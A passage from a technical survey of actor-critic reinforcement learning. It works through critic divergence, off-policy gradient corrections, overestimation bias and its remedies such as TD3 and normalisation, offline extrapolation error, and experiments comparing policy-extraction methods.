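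The critic estimates the value of each of the first six states as 2wᵢ + w₈, where wᵢ is a separate weight for each state and w₈ is shared. It estimates the value of the seventh as w₇ + 2w₈. If w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, the first six states each have a value of 3 and the seventh has a value of 12. With γ = 0.99, a transition from one of the six to the seventh gives a TD error of 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88, while a transition from the seventh state to itself gives only −0.12.

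Consider one update from each state, again ignoring the learning rate. The six large errors together raise w₈ by 53.28, and the seventh state lowers it by 0.24. Because w₈ counts double in the seventh state, that state's value rises by about 106, while the values of the other six each rise by about 89. The targets for those six states are based on the seventh state's value, so they rise faster than the six estimates, and the next TD errors are larger.

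Setting all the weights to zero would represent the true values exactly, so the critic doesn't diverge for lack of capacity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the example also involves no deep network. In on-policy data, almost every transition would be from the seventh state to itself, and each of those lowers the inflated value.

### The term that off-policy actors drop

The actor can also go wrong on off-policy data, even when its critic is exact. Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, presented what they describe as the first actor-critic algorithm for off-policy learning, Off-PAC. A fixed behaviour policy b gathers the data. The critic uses a gradient-TD method to evaluate the actor's policy π, and the actor tries to increase

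J = Σ d(s)V(s)

where the sum runs over states and d(s) is how often b visits state s. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) under the actor's probabilities, so the gradient has two terms:

∇J = Σ d(s) Σ [∇π(a|s)Q(s,a) + π(a|s)∇Q(s,a)]

with the inner sum over actions. Off-PAC keeps the first term and drops the second, which is hard to estimate one step at a time. The dropped term measures how changes in the actor's later choices alter the value of acting now, as when an actor update made an action leading to the earlier two-action state more valuable.

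Degris and colleagues first claimed that the shortened gradient would be zero at every true local optimum, but they later published an erratum limiting the theory to tabular actors, which store separate parameters for each state. With shared parameters, an update that helps in one state can do harm in another, and the shortened gradient may not be the gradient of any objective. In their experiments, their algorithm, Off-PAC, still beat three value-based methods on three benchmark tasks with randomly chosen behaviour. In one of the tasks, it was the only method that learned to reach the goal reliably.

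The theory is now stronger for tabular actors. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2021) proves that, given exact action values, such an actor can weight its updates by any distribution of states and still reach the best policy, as long as the total weight on every state grows without limit during training. On-policy updates can break that condition by neglecting states the actor rarely visits, so off-policy data may help. The result doesn't cover actors that share parameters across states, but Laroche and Tachet des Combes conjecture that neural networks have enough capacity to avoid the worst cases.

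### A perfect critic and a worse policy

*An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018) describes a small problem in which Off-PAC's gradient makes a good policy worse. From a start state, action A0 leads to state S1 and action A1 leads to S2. One more action from either state ends the episode. A0 is better in S1 and A1 is better in S2, but the actor receives the same input in both states, so it must use the same action probabilities. The behaviour policy picks A1 three times out of four, so the start state makes up 50% of the data, S1 12.5% and S2 37.5%.

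Suppose A0 earns 2 in S1, A1 earns 1 in S2, and nothing else earns a reward. Without discounting, the best policy always takes A0 and collects 2 from the start state. But the shortened gradient has a term of 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 in favour of A0 and one of 0.375 × 1 = 0.375 in favour of A1, so it pushes the actor towards A1 in both S1 and S2. Once the probability of A0 in those states falls below a third, S2 becomes more valuable than S1, and the actor switches to A1 in the start state as well.

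Imani and colleagues started their actor with a 90 per cent probability of A0 everywhere and gave it exact action values, but it still moved to the worse policy. With the illustrative rewards, the objective J and the actor's average shortfall on the behaviour data are as follows.

| Policy | J | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Start: A0 with probability 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.45 |
| Where Off-PAC's gradient leads: always A1 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
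| Best: always A0 | 1.25 | 0.38 |

Training on the shortened gradient lowers both the shortfall and the objective. The final policy has a smaller shortfall than the best policy. The best policy's shortfall comes entirely from S2, a state it never enters but which is common in the data. Disagreement measured on replayed data can therefore be lower for the worse actor.

The off-policy policy-gradient theorem of Imani and colleagues removes the need to estimate the dropped term separately by changing the weight of each state. They call the new weight m an emphatic weighting. In its simplest form it is

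m(s′) = d(s′) + γ Σ m(s)π(a|s)P(s′|s,a)

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a, and P is the probability that the action leads to s′. A state gets its own share of the data plus some of the weight of every state from which the actor would reach it. In the example, S1's weight becomes 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.575 and S2's becomes 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.425. The comparison is now 1.15 for A0 against 0.425 for A1, and the actor moves towards the best policy.

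An agent has to estimate these weights from experience. ACE, the algorithm that Imani and colleagues propose, estimates them with a running product of importance ratios, which can become very noisy when the actor and the behaviour policy differ. A parameter sets how much of the extra weight to include, and including half of it was enough to reach the best policy in the three-state problem. In an 11-state version, ACE performed worse than an actor that used the exact weights. With continuous actions, it did not outperform the deterministic policy gradient, which omits the same term that Off-PAC does.

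*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) later proved that Off-PAC's gradient is not zero at the best policy in the counterexample, which the earlier paper had shown only by experiment. The proof adds an entropy bonus to keep the best policy's parameters finite. The paper also found that the shortened gradient leads to the same solution as the full gradient if the actor has enough capacity, which helps to explain why methods based on the shortened gradient often work. Estimating the emphatic weights directly reduced the noise, and this version matched or beat Off-PAC in every setting tested.

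Hamid Reza Maei, who had found the error in the original Off-PAC theory, used a different method in *Convergent Actor-Critic Algorithms Under Off-Policy Training and Function Approximation* (2018). His algorithm combines a gradient-TD critic with an actor that follows the true gradient, and he gives a proof that the algorithm converges.

### How often deep agents diverge

Deep Q-networks (DQN) combine all three ingredients of the triad but still learned to play many Atari games. A DQN agent trains a neural network to estimate Q, replays old experience and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants on 57 Atari games to find out when such agents become unstable. They ran each variant three times per game, for about 20 million frames per run. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100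 in magnitude. They called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence.

No run produced unbounded values, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61 per cent of runs with plain Q-learning, whose target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest current estimate. Soft divergence was much rarer when next-state values came from an older copy of the network, called a target network. Double Q-learning keeps the target network and also uses separate networks to choose the next action and to evaluate it. About 10 per cent of its runs diverged softly.

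A target network alone would not stop the two-state critic from diverging. While the target network's copy of w stays fixed, w moves towards 1.98 times that copy, and the next copy takes the larger value. van Hasselt and colleagues confirm that a target network only slows the divergence.

Other results, except those for network size, matched the theory of the triad. With plain Q-learning, replacing one-step targets with ten-step targets, which rely less on bootstrapping, cut soft divergence from 94 to 21 per cent of runs. Replaying surprising transitions more often, which distorts the mix of states, raised it from 52 to 77 per cent, and from 2 to 23 per cent with double Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less, but with plain Q-learning the rate rose from 53 per cent for small networks to 67 per cent for larger ones. The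 larger networks still played better.

Many estimates rose above a million and then fell back below 100. In the two-state example, the critic's estimates can also rise sharply and then converge to zero if the critic gets a second adjustable parameter, u, and values the states at w(1 + u) and w(2 + u).

These rates come from short runs of 2018 network designs, with one training update for every four agent steps. They can't be carried over to actor-critic agents that normalise their networks or make many updates per step.

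### Obeying a critic that has diverged

DQN has no separate actor. Apart from a 1 per cent chance of a random action, the agents in the Atari study took the action their network rated highest, so their shortfall was close to zero. The runs with unrealistic values still tended to score worse, and a failure to act on the evaluation can't explain the lower scores. Some plain Q-learning runs played reasonably well with values around 1,000, probably because the network still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The size of the critic's error matters less to an actor than whether the error changes that order.

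A trained actor can follow the critic just as closely. Suppose an agent can either take a guaranteed reward of 1 and stop, or move into the first state of the two-state example, which is actually worth nothing. After 100 updates, the critic values the move at about 11,400. An actor that makes the move has no shortfall but loses the reward of 1. If the actor has not yet adjusted to the critic's values and still takes the reward, it has a shortfall of about 11,400 even though it makes the better choice.

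*The Problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) describes an actor that fails to use what the critic has learned. DDPG is a deep actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. In the paper's one-dimensional task, a tiny step to the left earns the reward, yet in about 1 per cent of runs the actor ended up always moving right. The critic had learned high values for the rewarded steps, but its estimate had zero slope around the action the actor was taking, so the actor stopped learning. Switching to data from the best policy after 20,000 steps did not restart the actor's learning. Matheron and colleagues prove that this deadlock can occur without any function-approximation error, so they don't attribute it to the deadly triad.

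## Experiments on critics that overestimate

A critic can mislead its actor without diverging. Even if the critic's errors average to zero across actions, the action with the highest estimate tends to be one whose error is positive, so the estimate for the chosen action is too high on average. This effect, called overestimation bias, is one that actor-critic agents are prone to because training moves the actor towards actions the critic rates highly.

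### How choosing the highest estimate creates a bias

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the bias for Q-learning. Suppose a state has m equally good actions, and the critic's error for each one is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e. The chance that one error lies below x is y = (x + e)/2e, and the chance that all m do is yᵐ. The largest error can be written as 2ey − e, where y lies between 0 and 1 with density myᵐ⁻¹. Its average is therefore

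∫₀¹ (2ey − e)myᵐ⁻¹ dy = 2em/(m + 1) − e = e(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With e = 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.33 on average for two actions and by about 0.82 for ten. With one action, the bias is zero because there is no choice to make. A Q-learning target multiplies the bias by γ.

These figures are the maximum for errors of this kind. If the best action is better than the rest by more than 2e, no error can make another action look better, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in robot navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and a small one in games with few good moves.

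Overestimation doesn't require uniform or independent errors. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that if the errors on m equally good actions sum to zero and their average square is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The bound holds whether the errors come from noisy rewards, an inflexible network or a moving target.

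Even a small bias can matter when the goal is far away, because discounting brings the values of neighbouring states close together. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, one state might be worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387 and the state before it 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. If there are five equally good actions with errors of up to 0.075, one update adds an average of 0.045. That raises the farther state's value to 0.394, above the nearer one's. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle, and the robot failed completely at γ = 0.98 even with their best function approximator. With one of the weaker approximators, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

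### Errors that change the ranking

An overestimate doesn't necessarily make the actor worse, as some of the earlier Atari runs suggested. In the two-action state described above, left is worth 1 and right is worth 3. If the critic adds 5 to both, its estimates become 6 and 8, and the state's value rises from 1.4 to 6.4. The advantages remain −0.4 and +1.6, so the average policy-gradient step doesn't change. If the critic instead adds 2.5 to left alone, its estimates are 3.5 for left and 3 for right, and the actor learns to prefer the worse action.

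With continuous actions, whether the critic's error misleads the actor depends on the error's slope. Suppose an action's true value is 3 − (a − 2)², which peaks at a = 2. A critic that adds 100 to the value of every action still leads the actor to a = 2. A critic whose error is 2a moves the peak to a = 3, where it predicts a value of 8 for an action whose true value is 2.

If a critic's error is the same for every action in a state, it can still lead to a worse choice of action one step earlier. When the critic overestimates all the actions in one state but not those in another, an action that leads to the first state looks better than it should. Van Hasselt and colleagues argued that errors vary between states in practice, and that bootstrapping spreads the false comparison to earlier states.

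"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" tested for overestimation on Atari games by comparing DQN's value estimates with the discounted returns that its trained policies collected. The estimates were often too high, sometimes vastly so. In two games with extreme overestimation, the scores fell when the overestimation began. The paper's remedy, Double DQN, is the version of double Q-learning described earlier. The current network chooses an action and the target network evaluates it, so an error that makes the action look attractive to the current network is less likely to inflate the target network's estimate. Double DQN brought the estimates closer to the actual returns and raised the scores on several games, which is stronger evidence that overestimation does harm than the falling scores alone.

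Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* introduced the use of two estimators in 2010 and showed that a double estimator can sometimes underestimate the highest true value.

### An actor that climbs the critic's errors

The actor in DDPG moves a little way uphill on the critic's values at each update instead of searching for the highest one, so it wasn't obvious that the same bias would appear. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that it does under mild conditions. The proof compares two small updates from the same starting actor, one along the critic's slope and one along the slope of the true values. The critic scores the first updated actor at least as high as the second, but the second's true value is at least as high as the first's. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the second actor, it can't underestimate the first,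 and it overestimates the first whenever the two actors differ in critic score or true value.

They then measured the bias in DDPG over a million steps on Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated walking tasks. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes that started from states in the stored experience. The critic clearly overestimated the return on both tasks.

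Double DQN's method for reducing overestimation made little difference here because the actor changed so slowly that the current and target networks gave almost the same estimates, with almost the same errors. Using two actors and two critics worked better but still left some overestimation, because the critics learned from the same stored experience and used each other's estimates in their targets.

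Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a poor critic overrates an action, the actor moves towards it, and the critic then uses that action's inflated value in its next targets. They looked for this loop by training critics on Hopper with the actor either fixed or still learning. They also varied the speed of the target network, whose weights θ′ follow the critic's weights θ by the rule

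θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′

At τ = 1 the target network is a copy of the current critic, while at τ = 0.01 it moves 1 per cent of the way towards the critic at each update. When the actor was fixed, the estimates were more volatile at τ = 1 but converged in much the same way for every value of τ. When the actor kept learning from the critic, fast-moving targets made the values diverge. The critic in the two-state example of the deadly triad diverges without any actor to exploit its errors, but on Hopper the values diverged only when the actor was also learning. Evidence from one task can't show how often this happens.

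Slow-moving targets help because each critic update leaves some TD error, and these errors add up over future steps. If the critic is 0.01 above its target at every step and γ = 0.99, it overestimates the return by 1. A slow-moving target gives the critic time to reduce the error before the actor acts on it.

### TD3's three changes

Fujimoto and colleagues built three remedies into TD3, short for twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient. The first is to train two critics and use the lower of their estimates in the target for both:

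y = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′,a′), Q₂′(s′,a′))

where the primes on Q₁ and Q₂ mark the target networks. The actor follows only the first critic.

The effect of taking the minimum depends on how well the actor finds the first critic's errors. Suppose each critic's errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the actor takes whichever of m equally good actions the first critic rates highest. The average errors for that action are as follows.

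| Number of actions | First critic | Second critic | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 2 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 10 | +0.82 | 0 | −0.02 |

With ten actions, taking the minimum of the two critics almost cancels the bias, but with one action there is no bias and the minimum creates an underestimate. Real critics that share data and targets tend to make similar mistakes, so the second critic's error is usually not zero. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that critics stored as tables converge to the correct optimal values. Both critics move towards the same target, so the gap between them shrinks until taking the minimum no longer has an effect. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

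TD3's second remedy is the slower actor mentioned earlier. The actor and the target networks change only once for every two critic updates.

The third remedy adds a little random noise to the next action when computing the target. A deterministic actor can settle on a narrow false peak in the critic's estimates, and the noise averages the peak with the estimates for nearby actions. If the critic overestimates by 10 within a range of actions 0.1 wide, an actor in the middle of that range makes the target 10 too high. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the setting in TD3, the action stays inside the range only about a fifth of the time, so the target is about 2 too high on average.

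Fujimoto and colleagues tested each part by running ten trials of a million steps for every version. The table gives average returns at the end of training. The retuned DDPG uses TD3's network design and settings without the three remedies.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with lower of two critics | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
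| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without lower of two critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without smoothed targets | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

On Ant, almost all of the improvement depends on the second critic. On Hopper, none of the three remedies does much on its own, but together they triple the return. On HalfCheetah, TD3 does slightly better without using the lower of two critics' estimates, and adding that remedy alone to DDPG makes it clearly worse. The table measures returns rather than critic error, so it doesn't show how much of each gain came from more accurate values. Separate measurements on Hopper and Walker2d confirmed that using the lower estimate greatly reduces overestimation.

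These remedies don't help an actor that gets no signal from its critic. Matheron and colleagues extend their explanation of DDPG's deadlock to TD3 in deterministic tasks with rare rewards. If both critics are flat around the actor's current action, the lower of the two is flat too.

### When caution holds back exploration

Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation far preferable to overestimation because an actor avoids underrated actions, so their errors don't spread through later targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar advice, since underestimation may slow improvement but overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that only seem good. However, an agent that avoids an underrated action never collects the data that would correct the estimate, as in the earlier two-action example.

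Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, call this problem pessimistic underexploration. Suppose both critics value a familiar action at 2, while one values an unfamiliar action at 1 and the other values it at 5. The unfamiliar action is actually worth 3. The actor uses the lower estimate for each action, 2 and 1, so it settles on the familiar action and earns 1 less than it could. That choice is the best one by those estimates, and nothing in the actor's new experience reveals the mistake. An entropy bonus keeps some randomness in the actor's choices, but it doesn't direct exploration to the places where the critic might be wrong.

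Ciosek and colleagues identified a second inefficiency in actors that add symmetric random noise to their actions. Such an actor explores equally in both directions, even if earlier versions of the policy have already covered one of them.

Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) still trains the actor and critics on the lower estimate but gathers data with a separate exploration policy. This policy follows an optimistic estimate, the mean of the two critics plus a multiple of half the gap between them. With a multiple of 1, the unfamiliar action gets 3 + 2 = 5, so the agent is likely to try it. A limit on how far the exploration policy may differ from the actor keeps the data relevant. For a single continuous action and a limit of δ, measured as KL divergence, the best exploration policy shifts the actor's mean by √(2δ) standard deviations in the direction that increases the optimistic estimate.

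Optimism in OAC affects which action the agent tries, but never enters the critics' targets directly. In ordinary overestimation, the critic learns the inflated value, and the agent treats it as established.

The benefit was clearest on Humanoid, the hardest of the five tasks tested, where OAC reached an average return of 5,033 (±147) against 4,586 (±117) for soft actor-critic (SAC). The 90 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap. SAC is a widely used algorithm that combines an entropy bonus with the lower of two critics' estimates. OAC improved less on Ant and not at all on Walker2d, and results on HalfCheetah were too variable to judge. When Ciosek and colleagues made the exploration policy follow the lower estimate instead, performance fell on Humanoid and changed little elsewhere. So optimism contributed to the Humanoid result, but pessimistic underexploration probably doesn't hurt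 performance equally on every task.

*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tries another compromise. Early in training the actor follows more optimistic estimates, which lead it towards actions whose values are uncertain, and the optimism fades as training proceeds.

### Which remedies still matter

The early experiments mostly compared one new algorithm with a few older ones. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested 64 versions of SAC on 14 simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. Seven tasks, mostly walking and running, came from the DeepMind Control Suite, and the other seven, in which a robot arm manipulates objects, came from MetaWorld. They ran every version with 2 and with 16 training updates per step of experience.

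Their versions combined three kinds of remedy. Some remedies made the critic pessimistic, by taking the lower of two estimates or by adjusting the degree of pessimism during training. Others changed the critic's network. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales the activity within a layer to a standard average and spread, which makes extreme estimates for unfamiliar actions less likely. The rest tried to preserve the network's ability to learn, such as by periodically resetting all of its weights and retraining it on the stored experience.

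Layer normalisation, spectral normalisation (which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input) and resets are general-purpose changes, but they reduced the critic's error more than the pessimistic methods designed to counter overestimation. When an agent already used normalisation or resets, adding pessimism often reduced its returns. Taking the lower of two critics helped in the locomotion tasks as a group but significantly hurt performance in MetaWorld. It also hurt performance in one locomotion task, which involved hopping, and no other remedy restored it.

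One possible reason is that MetaWorld critics underestimate about as much as they overestimate. Nauman and colleagues found this in most MetaWorld tasks, whereas overestimation was much more common in the Control Suite. Taking the minimum when there is no upward bias creates a downward one, as the table of average errors shows.

On both benchmarks, overestimation still correlated more strongly with low returns than any other measure the researchers tracked, except in two difficult tasks with a simulated dog. In those tasks, the size of the critic's gradients predicted returns better, and layer normalisation was essential for learning. These correlations don't show whether overestimation caused the low returns, because a poor policy can also cause overestimation. The comparisons between versions of the agent are better evidence because the researchers changed only the remedy.

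No remedy was best on every task. Layer normalisation did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalisation was more reliable. In a test with camera images instead of joint positions, layer normalisation raised the score on the hopping task from 75 to 116 but lowered the score on swinging up a two-link pendulum from 173 to 88. That test had only three runs per version. The main results cover a single algorithm with fairly small networks.

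Later work supports the emphasis on normalisation, at least in some settings. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied agents that learn small corrections to an existing controller. On a peg-insertion task, agents without critic normalisation failed almost completely, whatever the size of the corrections allowed. Two types of normalisation worked well, with little difference between them.

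Designers still use the lower of two critics' estimates. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), whose critics predict a whole distribution of returns, uses the distribution with the lower average. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) replaces the minimum with a less pessimistic target based on a loss that weights positive and negative errors differently. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, questions the need for pessimism in agents that can gather new experience, and suggests that normalisation and resets could replace it. For those agents, the evidence favours trying normalisation first, then checking whether taking the minimum improves performance on the particular task.

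### Actions missing from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Overestimating an action is much more dangerous in this setting, because the agent can't discover the mistake by trying the action. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this problem extrapolation error. The critic's target includes the estimated value of the action the actor would take next, and if the dataset contains nothing similar, no data supports that estimate.

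Suppose an agent can choose any action a between 0 and 2, and the true value of action a is 2a − a², which peaks at 1 when a = 1. The dataset contains only the actions 0 and 0.5, which have values of 0 and 0.75. A critic that fits a straight line through these points estimates every action's value as 1.5a. It has no error on its training data, but it predicts a value of 3 for the action 2, whose true value is 0.

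| Actor's choice | Critic's estimate | True value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the critic to a = 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay with the data at a = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

The actor that agrees with the critic does worse. An online agent would try a = 2, receive no reward and correct the line. The offline agent keeps its false estimate of 3, and bootstrapping passes it back to the states that lead to this one. More training on the same data doesn't help, because the critic already fits that data perfectly.

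*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several methods on Atari datasets, each collected by a single policy. Most did worse than the policy that had collected their data, even though they could have matched it by imitation. The strongest methods also had the most stable value estimates, which is consistent with extrapolation error causing the difference but doesn't prove it.

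The problem also arises in milder form when an agent is still gathering data, because its actor may prefer actions that are rare in the stored experience. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activity using averages over the examples it is processing, can make this worse depending on which averages are used. Performance fell significantly when the critic scored the actor's new actions using averages from that same batch. Using averages stored from earlier training made learning stable and improved on the original algorithm, though it did poorly on one task with a small store of experience.

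### Why designers keep the actor near the data

The 2018 offline study proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which keeps the agent's choices close to the actions in its dataset. In the example, BCQ would choose an action near 0.5 even though the critic predicts a higher value for 2. The designer accepts this large shortfall from the critic's highest estimate because the critic's highest estimates are for the actions it has the least data on. A version of BCQ for discrete actions outperformed the earlier methods on the Atari benchmark.

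Another approach changes the critic. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty during training that keeps estimates low, so that the actor doesn't learn to prefer unfamiliar actions. Thrun and Schwartz had suggested a similar method in 1993, which was to train the function approximator on artificial examples with low values wherever real data is sparse.

The two approaches can produce the same behaviour but very different measured disagreement. If the critic in the example subtracts 3 from its estimates for all actions above 0.5, its estimate for action 2 falls from 3 to 0, and action 0.5 becomes the best, with an estimate of 0.75. The actor still takes 0.5, but its shortfall is now zero instead of 2.25. A large shortfall in an offline agent may therefore be a deliberate safeguard, and a small one may only mean that the designer put the safeguard into the critic.

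Both kinds of protection can keep the actor from the best action. In the example, that action is 1, which lies outside the data, so an actor held at 0.5 gives up 0.25. According to *A Tutorial*, current guarantees for offline learning typically require data that covers the actions of at least one good policy and a critic flexible enough to represent its own updated targets. If the data omits the good actions, caution can't reveal them, though it can still prevent a disastrous choice. How closely the actor should stay to the data depends on how far the critic can be trusted beyond it. Designers control this through the policy-extraction objective, the rule that turns a learned critic into a policy.

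## Experiments that hold the critic fixed and test the actor

An agent can get a low return because its critic ranks actions wrongly or because its actor makes poor use of a good ranking. Researchers can separate these explanations by training a critic, freezing it, and deriving several policies from it by different methods. All the policies are subject to the same critic errors, so any difference between their returns comes from how the policies were extracted.

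The design works cleanly only if the actor plays no part in training the critic. In DDPG and TD3, the critic's targets depend on the actor's next action, so a different actor would produce a different critic. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method for fixed datasets, trains its critic without an actor. It fits V to the Q values of actions in the data and penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Suppose the data contains left and right equally often in the earlier two-action state, where their Q values are 1 and 3. Weighting both kinds of error equally gives V = 2. If underestimates count nine times as much, V rises to 2.8, close to the highest Q in the data. At that value, the weighted errors balance, since 0.9 × (3 − 2.8) = 0.1 × (2.8 − 1).

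Hamza and Chen's proof also separated the two sources of error. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (Lin, Miao and Zhang, 2026) does the same for learning from a fixed dataset.

### One critic, three ways to obtain an actor

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) applied this design in 15,488 training runs to find out why offline reinforcement learning often does worse than plain imitation, despite having a value function to guide it. The usual explanation was that the value function is inaccurate.

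The experiments used eight simulated environments, including walking robots, a four-legged robot in a maze, a kitchen, and object manipulation from camera images. Critics were trained with two methods in each environment, which gave 16 settings. The first method was always IQL. The second was contrastive RL for tasks with a specified goal and SARSA for the rest. SARSA estimates the value of the policy that collected the data, and contrastive RL estimates how likely an action is to lead to the goal.

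They then extracted policies by three methods. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the dataset but gives more weight to actions that the critic rates above average. It maximises the average over the data of

exp(α(Q(s,a) − V(s))) log π(a|s)

where a larger α makes the actor more selective. DDPG+BC combines the deterministic policy gradient with behavioural cloning, which is another name for imitation. It maximises the average of

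Q(s,μ(s)) + c log π(a|s)

where μ(s) is the actor's mean action, a is the action in the data and c sets the strength of the imitation. The third method, SfBC, trains an actor purely by imitation. At each step it draws N actions from that actor and takes

the aᵢ with the highest Q(s,aᵢ), for i = 1 to N

All three keep the actor near the data, because the critic's errors there are usually smaller.

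Park and colleagues also varied the amount of data for the critic and for the actor separately. If extra critic data raises the score and extra actor data doesn't, the critic is limiting the agent's performance. The table gives scores for some settings, averaged over all combinations of data amounts.

| Environment and critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| exorl-walker, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
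| exorl-walker, SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| exorl-cheetah, SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| kitchen, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| antmaze-large, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| antmaze-large, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gc-roboverse, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

On exorl-walker, a walking task whose data came from exploratory policies, changing the extraction method from AWR to DDPG+BC with the IQL critic raised the score by 92 points. Changing the critic's training method moved the DDPG+BC score by only 2 points. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings. The exception was gc-roboverse, the camera-based manipulation task, with an IQL critic.

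The critic mattered more in antmaze-large, a long maze with rare rewards and poor data, because no extraction method can make up for a critic that ranks the actions badly. All three methods scored zero with the SARSA critic but had some success with the IQL critic.

Park and colleagues tuned α, c or N separately for every combination of data amounts, so they compared each method at its best. Someone with only a fixed dataset would have to tune the method without testing the resulting policies, and might not reproduce the same gaps. The study also covers only continuous actions, so its results may not apply to agents such as DQN that need no separate actor.

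### Why weighted imitation uses less of the critic

AWR can only blend actions that are already in the data. In the earlier offline example, the dataset contains the actions 0 and 0.5, the critic estimates every action between 0 and 2 as 1.5a, and the true value is 2a − a². If the actor is a Gaussian with variance 1, AWR sets its mean to a weighted average of 0 and 0.5. Raising α moves the mean towards 0.5 but never past it. SfBC has the same limit if its imitation actor proposes only those two actions. With four candidates, it picks 0.5 fifteen times out of sixteen.

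DDPG+BC sets the mean to 0.25 + 1.5/c, which can lie outside the data.

| Method | Mean action | Critic's estimate | True value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWR, very large α | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| DDPG+BC, c = 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| DDPG+BC, c = 1 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

With c = 2, the actor finds the best action, which isn't in the dataset. With c = 1, it follows the same critic too far and does worse than AWR. The shortfall drops with each row, while the true value rises and then falls.

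On exorl-walker, Park and colleagues saw the same restriction in the actions themselves. AWR's actions clustered near the middle of the range, while DDPG+BC's spread more widely.

AWR also learns from fewer examples than the dataset contains, because its weights are exponential. A transition with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about as much as 3,000 transitions with a weight of e². On the smallest maze dataset, a high α made the actor overfit severely.

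Another weakness of AWR is that its weights are always positive, so it raises the probability of every recorded action, including the bad ones. Normally, raising the probability of one action lowers the probability of others in the same state, since they must sum to 1. But a dataset of continuous states may contain each state only once, with a single action. A flexible actor can then memorise all the recorded actions, and AWR becomes plain imitation.

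Experiments that varied the amounts of actor and critic data separately support this account. In the maze task with specified goals, the amount of actor data limited AWR's performance at every α tested. It also limited DDPG+BC when the imitation term was strong, but when the term was weak, the amount of critic data was the limit. An imitation term of intermediate strength gave much better scores for nearly all data amounts.

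### States that the dataset doesn't cover

An actor can match the critic's ranking on every state in the dataset and still choose badly in a state it has never seen. To measure this, Park and colleagues compared actors with expert policies on six tasks. They calculated the squared difference between the actor's and the expert's actions in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the actor reached when it ran.

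IQL agents then continued learning from new experience. In many tasks, the difference shrank in the states the actor reached but stayed flat in both sets of dataset states. The difference in the reached states also best predicted performance. The actors had apparently learned about as much as they could on familiar states, and their remaining mistakes were in unfamiliar ones.

In this experiment, IQL keeps updating the critic as new data arrives, so the critic isn't fixed and may account for some of the improvement. Distance from an expert's action is also an imperfect measure, because a state may have several good actions that are far apart.

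Park and colleagues also tested a correction with a frozen critic. After the actor proposes an action, the agent moves it uphill on Q before executing it:

a ← a + β∇Q(s,a)

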